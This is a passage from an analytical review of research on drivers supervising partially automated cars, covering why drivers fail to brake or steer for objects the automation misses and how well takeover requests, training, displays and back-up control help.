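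The rest of the delay may have causes other than misplaced trust. The researchers had told participants that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard, so they had no good reason to expect it to brake. They had also been asked to keep the automation on as much as possible, which discourages touching the pedal as a precaution. Drivers with their hands and feet off the controls need time to reach them. A separate time for hands on the wheel, as in the Volvo Cars analysis, would show how much of the second drivers spent reaching. Participants also met six events per drive, about one a minute, so they had learned to expect trouble.

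The point at which an experiment starts timing determines what it can find. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) put 38 drivers in a simulator at Villanova University. A voice asked them to take control, either because a pedestrian had entered the road or because a crashed car was blocking a lane. Each driver faced each hazard three times, after automated driving with no extra task, with a conversation and with a memory task. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian than with the crashed car, and the extra tasks made less difference than the type of hazard.

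These durations run from the driver's first input on the pedals or wheel until the hazard is cleared. They exclude the time spent looking, recognising and deciding, so a driver who hesitated for three seconds and then acted briskly would get a short time. The manoeuvres with the pedestrian may have lasted longer partly because that hazard took longer to play out. The simulator also logged speed and steering only once a second, which is too coarse to detect, in any one driver, a difference as small as the 0.8 seconds between high- and low-trust drivers. Azimi and colleagues also recorded heart rate, skin conductance and blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which can show strain over a stretch of driving. They left the first and last five seconds of each task period out of the heart rate variability measure, so it describes the driver's general state and cannot show when the driver made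 a decision during a three-second emergency.

### Feeling in control while reacting late

Self-reports can also contradict behaviour. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, with 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator in Delft. "Meaningful human control" is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people involved, and that a person should remain answerable for what it does. The participants overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, and could steer but not brake. In every automated trial, the car headed towards a motorcycle without alerting the driver, who had to steer it away.

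The driver and the automation shared the steering in one of two ways. In some trials, both applied force to the wheel throughout. In others, the automation yielded completely when the driver pushed hard enough, and took over again when the driver let go. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control.

Slower reactions went with higher ratings from drivers of how in control they felt (slope 0.24, *p* = .014), the opposite of what the researchers expected. These ratings had no detectable relation to the minimum TTC to the motorcycle, which measures how dangerous the moment became (*p* = .62).

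Drivers who feel more in control may react later because they are complacent. George and colleagues note that this explanation does not fit the comparison between the two kinds of steering, where continuous sharing brought both higher ratings of control and faster reactions. They suggest instead that a late reaction requires a larger correction, and that drivers feel more in charge when making a large correction than a small early one. If so, the correction produces the feeling of control, so these ratings have the same problem as trust ratings given after a crash.

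The finding may not replicate. It was one of 15 relations between ratings and behaviour that the researchers tested at the 5% level, and with 15 independent tests the chance of at least one false positive is 54% even if no relation exists. The participants were aged 23 to 36, came from one university and experienced a failure in each of eight automated trials. George and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for a method. For that purpose, the results are enough to show why a questionnaire cannot replace measuring response times, because drivers who said they had sufficient control had, if anything, responded later.

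## Why do drivers who see the object fail to act?

In the interviews, nearly all the drivers who crashed at AstaZero said they had expected the car to deal with the object. Victor and colleagues quote one driver who had been about to steer around the garbage bag but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". They also quote a driver from the trained group in Experiment 3, who recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this".

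Drivers' expectation that the car would act can explain the crashes only if the drivers who avoided the object did not share it or gave it up sooner. The published wording leaves this unclear. Pipkorn and colleagues write that 74% of the drivers who avoided the object "did expect or were uncertain about" an intervention by the car. Read literally, this means that most of these drivers also thought the car would or might act, but changed their minds in time. However, the sentence is meant to contrast them with the drivers who crashed, so it may be missing a "not". In that case, the two groups had different expectations from the start.

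In Experiment 1, where the car braked by itself, ten of the 30 drivers reported feeling an impulse to brake or steer before the car braked, but they waited instead of acting on it.

### Reacting to what one did not expect

Victor and colleagues explain the crashes with predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience and cognitive science. It holds that people constantly predict what they are about to see, hear and feel, and respond mainly to the difference between the prediction and what arrives. For a driver approaching an obstacle, the most important signal is looming, the growth of the object's image in the eye. An object of width *W* at distance *D* fills an optical angle of about

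θ ≈ W ÷ D

in radians, and if the car approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of about

growth ≈ W × v ÷ D²

The following figures assume a width of 1.8 metres for the balloon car and 0.6 metres for the bag, and a speed of 70 km/h.

| Distance | TTC | Balloon car: angle and growth | Garbage bag: angle and growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 3.1 s | 1.7°, 0.6° per second | 0.6°, 0.2° per second |
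| 40 m | 2.1 s | 2.6°, 1.3° per second | 0.9°, 0.4° per second |
| 20 m | 1.0 s | 5.2°, 5.0° per second | 1.7°, 1.7° per second |

Because the rate of growth depends on the square of the distance, an object's image hardly grows at first and then expands very quickly. The bag's image grows as fast at 35 metres as the balloon car's does at 60 metres, and drivers reach the 35-metre point 1.3 seconds later. If drivers steered when the image reached a fixed rate of growth, they would steer much later for the bag, but at AstaZero they did not steer significantly later.

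Drivers may instead use the ratio of the angle to its growth, which researchers call tau (τ). Dividing the first formula by the second gives *D* ÷ *v*, the time to collision, and the width cancels out. A driver can thus judge the time left without knowing how big the object is, which fits the similar steering times. (The lead car's swerve may also have prompted everyone to steer at about the same time.)

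How much looming drivers expect, meaning growth in the obstacle's image as they approach it, depends on who is supposed to brake. Drivers who control their own speed do not expect the gap to close unless they let it. If they expect the car to brake, they also expect the image to grow for a while, so the same growth surprises them less.

### How surprise adds up to a decision

In evidence accumulation models, a driver does not respond to the first sign of trouble but lets evidence build up. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, use a model that works as follows:

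1. A running tally of evidence starts at zero.
2. At each moment, the driver compares the looming they see with the looming they expected.
3. The difference raises the tally, and a larger difference raises it faster.
4. When the tally reaches a threshold, set at 1, the driver brakes.

As a formula, the tally changes each second by

k × (1/τ seen − 1/τ expected) − m + noise

The gain *k* sets the weight of surprise, and *m* stands for all other evidence for or against braking. Random noise accounts for some of the variation in response times.

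The table applies the model to the AstaZero cut-out to illustrate how much an expectation can delay a driver's response. Its values are calculated, not measured. The calculation uses a gain of 2.7, which Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues derived from five earlier simulator studies with surprised drivers, and leaves out *m* and the noise. Driver A expects no looming, while Driver B expects the car to brake at 5.5 m/s² from a TTC of two seconds, as the car in Experiment 1 did.

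| TTC | 1/τ both drivers see | 1/τ B expects | A's tally | B's tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 s | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 2.0 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.09 (acts) | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 0.67 | 0.56 | | 0.06 |
| 1.0 s | 1.00 | 0.63 | | 0.36 |
| 0.6 s | 1.67 | 0.69 | | 1.03 (acts) |

Both drivers see the same thing and are equally alert. Driver A acts about 2.1 seconds before reaching the object, just in time to stop, but Driver B acts 0.6 seconds before reaching it, too late even for a brisk swerve. In the real tests at AstaZero, low-trust drivers also acted earlier than high-trust drivers, but by a smaller margin.

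Some drivers may have expected their car to swerve rather than brake. It had followed the lead car for half an hour, and four of the six drivers who steered in Experiment 1 said they had wanted it to follow the lead car into the other lane. The lead car swerved about 20 metres from the object, so a driver who expected their own car to take the same path would see nothing wrong until about one second before impact. The AstaZero experiments did not test this explanation, but it could help explain why nearly half the drivers who crashed never steered.

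### A cruise control that silently stops braking

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested their model with 49 drivers in a moving-base simulator in Gothenburg. Each driver followed a white van at 100 km/h, first with plain cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic, and then with adaptive cruise control. The drivers did the steering throughout. The van braked six times in each drive, and the adaptive system failed to respond, without warning, the third and sixth times. Drivers had therefore seen the system brake properly twice before it first failed.

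Drivers braked later when the adaptive system failed than with plain cruise control. With both systems, they braked sooner if the van slowed harder, as a model based on looming predicts. Safe-D, a US university research centre, similarly found in a simulated platoon that drivers' performance depended more on how critical the situation was than on the type of alert they received.

Drivers also responded faster to the second failure of the adaptive system than to the first, whereas repetition made no significant difference with plain cruise control. When the researchers asked what had first alerted them to a failure, 27 of the 49 drivers said the system had not handled the situation as they expected. Another 12 had noticed the gap shrinking too much, and nine had not noticed a failure.

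Expectation is not the only possible reason for the delay. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compared two versions of their model:

- *Looming prediction*: drivers expect the looming that a working system would produce, and only the excess counts as surprise.
- *Lower gain*: supervising makes drivers less alert, so the same surprise raises the tally more slowly.

The lower-gain version fitted the braking times better. It scored 260.4 on the Akaike information criterion, compared with 266.4 for looming prediction. Lower scores are better, and the criterion penalizes each additional parameter. By the usual conversion, a six-point gap means about 20 times as much support for the lower-gain version. However, that version predicts a clearly shorter delay when the van brakes harder, and the experiment found no significant effect of this kind. The researchers also had to cut its gain from 4.8 to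 1.6 for the adaptive system, while the looming prediction version worked with the values from plain cruise control.

Real braking times varied more than looming prediction allowed, which was its main weakness. This may be because it assumes that every driver knows exactly how the system brakes. None of the participants used adaptive cruise control in their regular car, so they probably had different ideas about what it would do, and a model that included those differences might fit better. The two mechanisms can also operate together. All the participants drove with the adaptive system second, so tiredness may have added to the delay, although practice should have reduced it.

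At AstaZero, only two of the 76 drivers who could crash reported extreme sleepiness, so it cannot explain most of the 21 crashes. A milder loss of alertness could have contributed.

### When does the clock start?

These models deal with a vehicle or object straight ahead. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* describes this as a limitation of earlier accumulation models, which researchers had applied mainly to rear-end conflicts, and proposes a framework for a wider range of conflicts. In this approach, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) develops further, response time starts when something first contradicts the road user's expectations, not when an object appears.

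That changes what counts as a slow response in a cut-out. The contradiction begins when the object appears if the driver expects to handle it, but a driver who expects the car to brake meets no contradiction until the car fails to brake when it should. A response two seconds after the object appears may therefore come only one second after that driver had any reason to doubt the car. The surprise models in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* cover only external events, such as another road user's behaviour, so they would need to be extended to cover surprise about one's own car.

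*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) simulates which manoeuvre drivers choose and when they begin it. The simulated driver keeps to a plan until enough evidence accumulates that it is going badly, then considers new plans and picks the one with the best expected outcome, for example avoiding a collision without leaving the road. The researchers set the model's parameters by hand for two situations, a braking lead car and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. With the same settings, the model also reproduced how people responded to a car that failed to give way at an intersection.

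A supervising driver's current plan is to let the car drive, and a model of this kind could represent how long the driver sticks to that plan. Schumann and colleagues tested their model in three situations, none of which involved failing automation.

### When doing nothing is the right choice

In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) staged a similar scene with a car that did avoid the obstacle. The 36 participants spent about two hours in a Wizard-of-Oz car on public roads, then continued on a closed highway in Virginia at 72 km/h. A cardboard box lay in the lane behind a lead car. About 78 metres from the box, just under four seconds away, an experimenter in the back seat either braked or swerved around it at a moderate 0.3 g, while the lead car took the other action.

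Of the 34 participants with usable video, 22 were looking ahead just before the manoeuvre. Eight of the 22 reached for the wheel and two intervened, both by pressing the brake. Of the 12 who were looking elsewhere, three reached for the wheel and none intervened. Doing nothing was the right choice because the car dealt with the box by itself.

Britten and colleagues conclude that most participants trusted the car, but they inferred this from the participants' inaction and from earlier studies rather than measuring trust. The car was also in a Level 3 mode, and participants had been told that they did not need to watch the road or keep their hands on the wheel. They also knew that the person behind them could take control. The study therefore shows how people behave when they are allowed to let the car handle an obstacle, not how they behave when they are supervising it.

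Until the car acts, however, a driver in Virginia and a driver at AstaZero have much the same evidence: an obstacle is in the lane, their own car is travelling at a constant speed, and no warning has sounded. The comparison is even closer within the three Volvo Cars experiments, where drivers in Experiments 1 and 3 saw the same scene from three to two seconds before reaching the balloon car. Then the car in Experiment 1 braked and the car in Experiment 3 did not. Before that moment, drivers could have known which kind of car they were in only from their instructions. Afterwards, drivers in Experiment 3 could tell from the missing deceleration, but by then they had about 0.2 seconds to start braking or one second to start swerving.

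Waiting is still not a good decision. If a crash is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, a driver should act at once when the chance that the car will fail is greater than one in a thousand. Half an hour of faultless driving without meeting an obstacle cannot justify confidence that the risk of hitting one is that low. But drivers who wait may believe that they can still act later, and underestimate how soon it will be too late.

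Drivers also wait in emergencies without automation. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a "stimulus–wait–response" pattern in drivers who face an oncoming vehicle, and links it to uncertainty, the time left and the available escape routes. Waiting can make sense in a head-on conflict because the other driver may return to their own lane, and an early swerve may lead into their path. At AstaZero, early braking carried no such risk because there was no other traffic.

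Intervening can also cause harm. Britten and colleagues cite simulator research in which drivers who had to take over during a critical automated lane change tended to leave the lane or hit an obstacle. A rule that drivers should always override the car could therefore cause some crashes while preventing others.

### How well do other explanations fit?

Drivers may have looked at the object without noticing it (inattentional blindness), as happens with motorcycles at T-junctions. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, ten said they had not perceived the object before the lead car swerved, and another was unsure. According to Victor and colleagues, all 11 had their eyes on the path when the object was first visible. But an object 0.6 metres wide at 180 metres spans only 0.2 degrees, less than half the width of the full moon, so some drivers may have overlooked the bag because it was small and far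 away. It would help to know how many of the drivers who avoided the object had missed the first view.

A driver who misses the first view of the object loses several seconds to prepare, but that does not explain what happens once the object reappears. Eleven of the drivers who crashed tried to steer, so those eleven must have noticed something. Inattentional blindness could still explain why other drivers did nothing, although most of those in Experiment 2 attributed their inaction to trust, late realisation or doubt about their role.

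**Late detection** has more support as an explanation than the phrase "eyes on the conflict object" suggests. In Experiment 3, six of the 16 drivers who crashed (38%) looked away from the path at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash (7%; exact test, *p* = .008). Since all but one of the 76 drivers looked ahead throughout the last two seconds, nearly all of these glances must have come earlier, around the time the lead car swerved.

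The other ten drivers who crashed in Experiment 3 and all five who crashed in Experiment 2 had been watching the road for at least five seconds. They make up 15 of the 21 drivers who crashed, so late looking cannot be the whole explanation. The Leeds simulator study also suggests this, because drivers with automation acted later but did not look significantly later. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* treats its one significant difference in first fixations, for the pedestrian who stopped short of the kerb, as a possible false positive.

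Trust in automation may contribute to both late detection and misplaced expectation. Victor and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who trust automation more tend to monitor it less. The low attention that Tivesten and colleagues found among drivers who later crashed could be an early sign of the same trust that made them wait.

**Uncertainty about one's role.** Some of the drivers who crashed in Experiment 2 said they had been unsure how a supervisor should act. This uncertainty was probably not the main cause, because the trained drivers in Experiment 3 crashed almost as often, even though their training included a video of a driver having to brake or steer for an undetected obstacle. Three of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised early on that they had to intervene. Neither uncertainty about their role nor trust in the car explains these three crashes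 very well.

**Belief that a test cannot be dangerous.** The drivers who mentioned this belief had hit the bag in Experiment 2. Two of the five drivers who crashed in that experiment also said they had decided not to intervene. The belief could plausibly explain why drivers did not swerve around a bag. It explains the crashes into the balloon car less well, because most of the drivers who hit it had tried to steer. The manual drivers in Wiggerich's experiment also had reason to think their target was harmless, and all of them avoided it.

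Some drivers may fail to act because they are reluctant to cancel the automation. In Virginia, 11 participants reached for the wheel, fewer reached for the brake, and none used the cancel button. Britten and colleagues suggest that participants may have favoured the wheel because their training had emphasised that braking switches the system off. Holding the wheel let them prepare without ending the automated drive. A similar reluctance may have kept Wiggerich's Autopilot drivers from dropping back early. It is a much less convincing reason for doing nothing in the final second, when turning the wheel would have been enough.

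### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The drivers' accounts and the timings suggest that drivers who saw the object failed to act mainly because they expected the car to avoid it, and that late detection contributed to some of the crashes. Researchers could test these explanations by changing one part of the experiment, since each predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
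|---|---|---|
| Expectation that the car will act | Before the drive, half the drivers watch the car hit a bag and half watch it stop for one | Those who saw it hit the bag steer earlier, although both groups look at the road equally |
| Lower alertness | Half the drivers listen to something stimulating that leaves their eyes free | They respond earlier but expect just as much of the car |
| Inattentional blindness | A simulator screen goes blank one second after the object reappears, and drivers say what was ahead | Many who were looking at the object cannot name it |
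| Late detection | The lead car swerves only once an eye tracker shows that the driver is looking ahead | Far fewer drivers crash |
| Uncertainty about one's role | Half the drivers are under orders to steer around every object, whatever they think the car will do | They crash less, although they still expect the car to act |
| Belief that the test is harmless | A comparison group drives manually towards the same bag | Manual drivers hit it about as often |
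| Effort of cancelling | Light braking slows the car without switching the automation off | More drivers slow down when they first see the object |

Late detection may be the easiest explanation to test on the track, because a robot already controls the lead car at AstaZero and could time the car's swerve to the driver's gaze.

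## Do warnings, training or better displays lead drivers to act in time?

In Experiment 3 at AstaZero, 16 of the 60 drivers hit an object despite reminders and classroom training. Tests of a countermeasure therefore need to measure whether drivers brake or steer sooner in a conflict, as well as where they look and keep their hands.

### A request before the hazard appears

The clearest success on a track came with a takeover request. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the cut-out test with the balloon car at AstaZero, again with a half-hour drive behind a robot-controlled lead car. This time, two of the three groups could read or use a phone while a human operator in the back seat simulated unsupervised automation. None of the 48 drivers hit the balloon car.

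The request consisted of a tone and the message "Autopilot ending". Drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds to switch the automation off, and a voice then told them to drive. One group got the request 18 seconds before the object and another got it 9 seconds before. The researchers chose nine seconds because drivers in an earlier study had needed up to six seconds to switch off similar automation, and the object reappeared with three seconds left. The third group used adaptive cruise control, steered themselves and got no warning.

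| | Cruise control, no request | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Request to hands on the wheel | – | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Request to automation off | – | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Said they saw the object before the cut-out | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Lead car's swerve to start of steering | 0.47 s | 0.75 s | 0.65 s |
| Start of steering to object | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
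| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The times are estimated means. Even the drivers with the late request began to steer about a second earlier than the typical supervising driver in Experiment 3, whose median was between 1.3 and 1.6 seconds. In that experiment, 8 of 30 drivers hit the balloon car, compared with none of the 33 who got a request (exact test, *p* = .002). This is not a randomised comparison, because the two experiments took place at different times with different instructions, but they used the same track, object and lead-car manoeuvre.

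Drivers took about the same time to get ready whether the request came early or late. Those who got the early request could then watch the road, and twice as many of them noticed the balloon car from the crest. Pipkorn and colleagues also conclude that these drivers braked earlier as a precaution, but the braking counts in their results section contradict this, probably because the text swaps the two groups.

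Three of the 16 drivers with the early request took ten seconds or more to switch the automation off. Two of them failed on their first attempt with the buttons, and the third had a phone and a notebook and was sitting with both feet up on the seat. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, these drivers would probably have responded too late or even crashed if the request had come at nine seconds. Three crashes in a group of 17 would be 18%, which is also the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the zero crashes in the late group.

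A request can also draw a driver's eyes away from the road. Many drivers who got the late request were still looking elsewhere around the time the lead car swerved, which may explain their slightly slower steering. Pipkorn reports that for up to 15 seconds after a request, drivers pay less attention to the road ahead than manual drivers do. If a request comes just before a conflict, the driver may therefore be looking at the instrument panel when the obstacle appears.

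### Why the drivers without a warning also avoided the object

None of the 15 drivers in the cruise-control group crashed, although they received no request to act. They reacted to the lead car's swerve faster than either of the other groups, and all of them said they had understood that they had to act. This group is the closest to a manual baseline on this track, although the car controlled their speed. Among the 30 supervising drivers, 8 crashed. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .04), but with only 15 drivers, the cruise-control group's long-run crash rate could still be as high as 20%.

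Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers do not expect cruise control to steer around an obstacle. The drivers using cruise control had also been steering for half an hour, so they did not have to take back the steering. The result fits Wiggerich's finding that drivers who had to steer more reacted sooner.

By the time the balloon car reappeared, everyone who had received a takeover request was driving manually with their hands on the wheel, and all but one of the 33 said they had known it was up to them to act. The request may have helped less by warning of danger than by ending the period when both driver and car could be expected to respond. If so, the experiment tested manual driving after a handover, which is easier than deciding to override automation that appears to be working.

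### What the car cannot ask for

The researchers could time the request because they knew where the balloon car was. Outside the experiment, a car would need another way to locate the object. At 70 km/h, a car travels 175 metres in 9 seconds and 350 metres in 18 seconds. At 350 metres the crest still hid the object, so no camera on the car could have detected it. Pipkorn and colleagues mention communication between vehicles as one way to get such early notice.

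Even a perfect view of the garbage bag would not have helped, because the automation did not detect objects of that kind. A car can alert the driver only to limits it recognises, such as a fading lane marking or roadworks on its map, so a silent failure triggers no alert. Pipkorn and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to supervised automation.

Takeover requests at the limits a car recognises might make the limits it misses more dangerous, if drivers learn to wait for the signal. Some older simulator experiments reviewed in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) give grounds for this worry. Merat and Jamson (2009) found that most drivers with automation braked in critical events only after an alarm had sounded, though they did not examine whether the drivers were deliberately waiting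 for it. Abe and Richardson (2006) found that drivers with a late collision alarm sometimes braked later than drivers with no alarm, particularly when following at a distance.

Bliss and Acton varied how often a collision alarm was right. Drivers whose alarm was right half the time responded to it less often than those with a perfect alarm, but they collided less often with approaching vehicles and checked their mirrors more carefully before swerving. All these experiments tested alarms, but only Merat and Jamson's involved supervised automation. On a track, researchers could give one group several justified requests during the uneventful half hour and another group none, then let both meet the bag without a request. If the first group steered later, the earlier requests would have delayed drivers' responses to a hazard for which the system cannot issue one.

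### Training changed drivers' hands, not their responses

Russell and colleagues also ran their own experiment at Virginia Tech, with 96 participants in a modified Infiniti Q50 whose steering assistance could be made good or poor. The good version handled most curves, while the poor one wandered between the lane markings and needed help in every bend. With each version, half the participants learned from a video and a dealership-style introduction that the car would keep itself centred and might need help "in rare circumstances". The other half learned that they would "likely need to intervene". The instruction therefore matched the car for half the participants and contradicted it for the rest.

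After about 45 minutes on public roads, the participants drove back and forth on a test track at 40 mph. On some runs they only supervised the car, and on others they also answered text messages or watched a video. The emergency came on the seventh run, without an alert, and took one of two forms:

- *Lane departure*: a safety driver with hidden controls steered the car across the right lane marking.
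- *Reveal*: the vehicle directly ahead swerved away from a third vehicle, which had braked hard from 40 to 20 mph.

Participants whose instructions led them to expect a capable system had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, both on public roads and just before the emergency. These effects only just reached significance (both *p* = .048), and the true odds ratio could be anywhere between 1 and 9.

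Neither the instruction nor the car's actual ability significantly affected how long it took to resolve the emergency. Thirteen participants had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in. Some who faced the reveal watched the road but did not brake, and later said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". Trained drivers at AstaZero gave similar explanations for hitting the bag.

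The experiment is still a weak test of whether training can speed up a response. The two versions of the instruction differed in what they taught about steering, but the reveal called for braking. Russell and colleagues adjusted their analysis for the type of emergency, but report no separate effect of training on the lane departure, where one would most expect it. The test statistic for training was 2.8, not far below the 3.84 needed for significance, so a moderate effect remains possible.

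The resolution time is also a weak measure of what the driver did. It ran until the emergency was over, and the reveal could end when the adaptive cruise control had slowed the car to the speed of the vehicle ahead, so a participant who did nothing could still get a reasonable time. Texting took participants' eyes off the road for about 64 percentage points more of the time than supervising alone, but the type of task had no significant effect on the resolution time either. A measure that does not pick up an effect of texting might easily miss the effect of a training video.

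Experiencing the emergency also changed participants' behaviour. Afterwards, they looked away from the road eight percentage points less during the videos, and their odds of keeping their hands off the wheel roughly halved, even though they knew the researchers had planned no further surprise. Their trust ratings did not fall significantly. Since nobody faced a second emergency, the experiment does not show whether their greater caution would have made them respond faster. At AstaZero, five of the 16 drivers who had already seen the car drift later hit the bag.

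The Virginia training and the Volvo Cars course described what the automation could do but did not have drivers practise overriding it in front of an object. Such practice could be more effective, because drivers would rehearse the response as well as learn what the automation can do. To test this fairly, researchers would have to wait some days and then use a different object in a different place. Otherwise they would mostly measure how quickly people respond to an emergency they recognise.

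### Alerts, hands and a drifting car

Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), in *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, tested ways of keeping drivers attentive while the car steers. According to the 2021 analysis of the AstaZero videos, drivers in that study responded better to a silent lane drift when the system required them to hold the wheel after they ignored alerts. The hands-on-wheel reminders at AstaZero showed no such benefit when there was an object ahead.

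The two findings are compatible. A drifting car is already doing something wrong, and a driver holding the wheel has a hand on the control needed to correct it. With the bag, the driver must first decide that the car is not going to respond.

Russell and colleagues' participants resolved the lane departure in about half the time they needed for the reveal. That fits the argument, but the times would probably have differed anyway, because returning to a lane is a very different endpoint from matching another vehicle's speed.

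A Delft simulator study, *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), complicates the answer to this question. In it, 91 students drove a desktop simulator for less than three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop beside the screen. Two groups of 13 students each supervised automation that failed to detect two stationary obstacles, first a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle. One group had to keep a hand on the wheel, and the other kept their hands off it.

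Ten of the 13 participants with their hands off the wheel did not respond to the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who had a hand on the wheel (exact test, *p* = .005). Both groups looked away from the road about three-quarters of the time. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel reminds people of their responsibility for driving. Such a reminder could help distracted drivers more than those at AstaZero, who were already watching the road. The difference had disappeared a minute later, when two participants in each group failed to respond to the motorcycle.

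How the researchers identified responses may have exaggerated the first difference. They looked for changes in steering or braking between the obstacle's appearance and contact, and a hand resting on a wheel is likely to move it. Eleven of the 13 participants with a hand on the wheel steered, and none braked. Cabrall and colleagues report responses but not collisions for the supervising groups, so some of these movements may not have helped avoid the tree.

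The form of an alert matters too. In NHTSA's experiments with Level 2 and Level 3 automation, the most effective ways of handing control back to the driver included a non-visual signal. But a sound that makes a driver look up only helps them see the hazard. To show that an alert also helps drivers respond, a track test would have to find that it makes them steer earlier when they are already looking at an object the car has missed.

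### Showing what the car sees and plans

A display could tackle the driver's expectation directly, by showing that the car has not noticed the object. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tried this with 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator in Guangzhou. The display laid information over the driver's view of the road, in one of three forms:

- *Detections*: coloured boxes around the pedestrians, vehicles and signs that the car had detected.
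- *Plan*: a green line for the path the car intended to take over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded stopping zone.
- *Both together*.

A fourth group had no display. On a route through a town, each driver met six silent failures, in which no alarm sounded. One involved a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. During a failure, the displays showed no box around the hazard or drew the green line straight through the hazard.

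Drivers took over in about 85% of the events. The type of display had no significant overall effect on whether they took over (*p* = .2). Visibility and lighting mattered much more. Drivers responded about a second sooner when the hazard was in plain view and 0.6 seconds later when it was dark. With 12 drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Wang and colleagues put the chance of detecting a medium-sized effect at 43%.

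The researchers did find an indirect effect. Drivers with a display rated their awareness of the situation higher, and those with higher ratings were more likely to take over. For the display of detections, the statistical model estimates an indirect effect of 0.43 and a direct effect of almost zero, so the total is positive. For the display of the plan, the indirect effect is 0.33 and the direct effect is −0.34, so the total is almost zero. The direct effects are very uncertain, but a significant indirect effect does not prove that a display helps, because an opposing direct effect can cancel it out.

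The awareness ratings also have the same weakness as the trust ratings at AstaZero, because drivers gave them after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over in time.

Displaying the plan also raised trust, by 16 points when it was shown alone and 21 points when it was shown with the boxes. Trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91. A green line that avoids every obstacle for half an hour looks like proof that the car is competent. All 21 drivers who crashed at AstaZero reported high trust, so a display that raises trust without clearly improving takeovers could do more harm than good.

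This study counted a takeover once the driver had turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond a tenth of its travel. The simulator then paused, so a takeover does not show that the driver would have reached a safe outcome. The mean lead time was 1.1 seconds, barely enough for a brisk swerve. All drivers had practised with one silent failure beforehand, so none of the six test failures was their first.

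On the AstaZero track, the boxes could in principle answer the question that so many drivers got wrong. From the crest, a driver would see a box around the lead car and none around the bag, several seconds before the lead car swerved. However, a missing box at 180 metres might only mean that the car was still too far away to detect anything. The driver would have to know the system's range and notice a missing box on a display that is usually right. A convincing test would give drivers half an hour of driving with accurate boxes and no practice failure, and then measure the time between the surprise reaction and the start of steering. If the display corrects the driver's expectation, that interval should shrink.

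### Leaving the driver in charge

Cabrall and colleagues' main idea was to reverse the roles of driver and automation. In their other groups, the participant drove, and the automation took over as a back-up when an eye tracker detected that the driver had looked away from the road for too long. One version also required the car to predict that it was about to leave the road or hit something. Some participants could see on the dashboard when the back-up was active, while others did not know it existed.

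Drivers with a back-up looked away 54% of the time, about as much as those without any automation (53%) and much less than those who supervised the automation (75%). They also seemed more prepared to respond to the obstacles. The experimenter judged that the driver was not trying to avoid the obstacle in 3 of 102 encounters (3%), whereas the supervising drivers gave no response in 16 of 52 (31%). However, the first figure comes from an observer's impression and the second from steering and braking records.

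The collisions tell a less favourable story.

| Drivers who collided | Fallen tree | Stalled motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Back-up when the driver looked away (26) | 10 | 2 |
| Back-up when the driver looked away and the car predicted a conflict (25) | 20 | 13 |
| No automation (12) | 0 | 0 |

Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the 45 collisions to technical malfunctions. In another 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. One likely reason is that the eye tracker counted drivers as attentive only after they had looked at the road for four seconds. The researchers had intended two seconds, but a software error doubled it. The tree appeared about five seconds ahead and the motorcycle about two, so even the intended setting would have left no time to avoid the motorcycle.

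The paper concludes that having the back-up intervene only when it predicted a conflict reduced unnecessary automation without harming safety, because drivers spent no more time looking away from the road and felt no less safe. The collision counts do not support this, with 33 collisions in 50 encounters under that back-up and 12 in 52 under the simpler one. But the comparison is not fair, because the simpler back-up slowed the car whenever the driver looked away, and its users covered an average of only 1,937 metres. The motorcycle was roughly 2,330 metres along the route, estimated from two minutes' driving at 70 km/h, so many of them may never have reached it.

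The idea deserves a better test than this simulator study, because the AstaZero drivers with cruise control responded well when steering for themselves. Nearly all the drivers who hit the bag or the balloon car were looking ahead in the final seconds before impact. With a working back-up, the automation would have been off by then and they would have been driving.

Before it is tested on a track, the back-up has to be able to return control as soon as the driver brakes or steers, whatever gaze direction the eye tracker records. The hardest case is then a driver who looks away just as the lead car reveals an object that the automation cannot detect, so that the back-up takes over and drives straight at it. Researchers could stage this by having the lead car swerve when the driver glances away from the road, and doing the same for a second group driving manually. Drivers with the back-up would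 have to do at least as well as the manual group, since those who rely on it may look away for longer.

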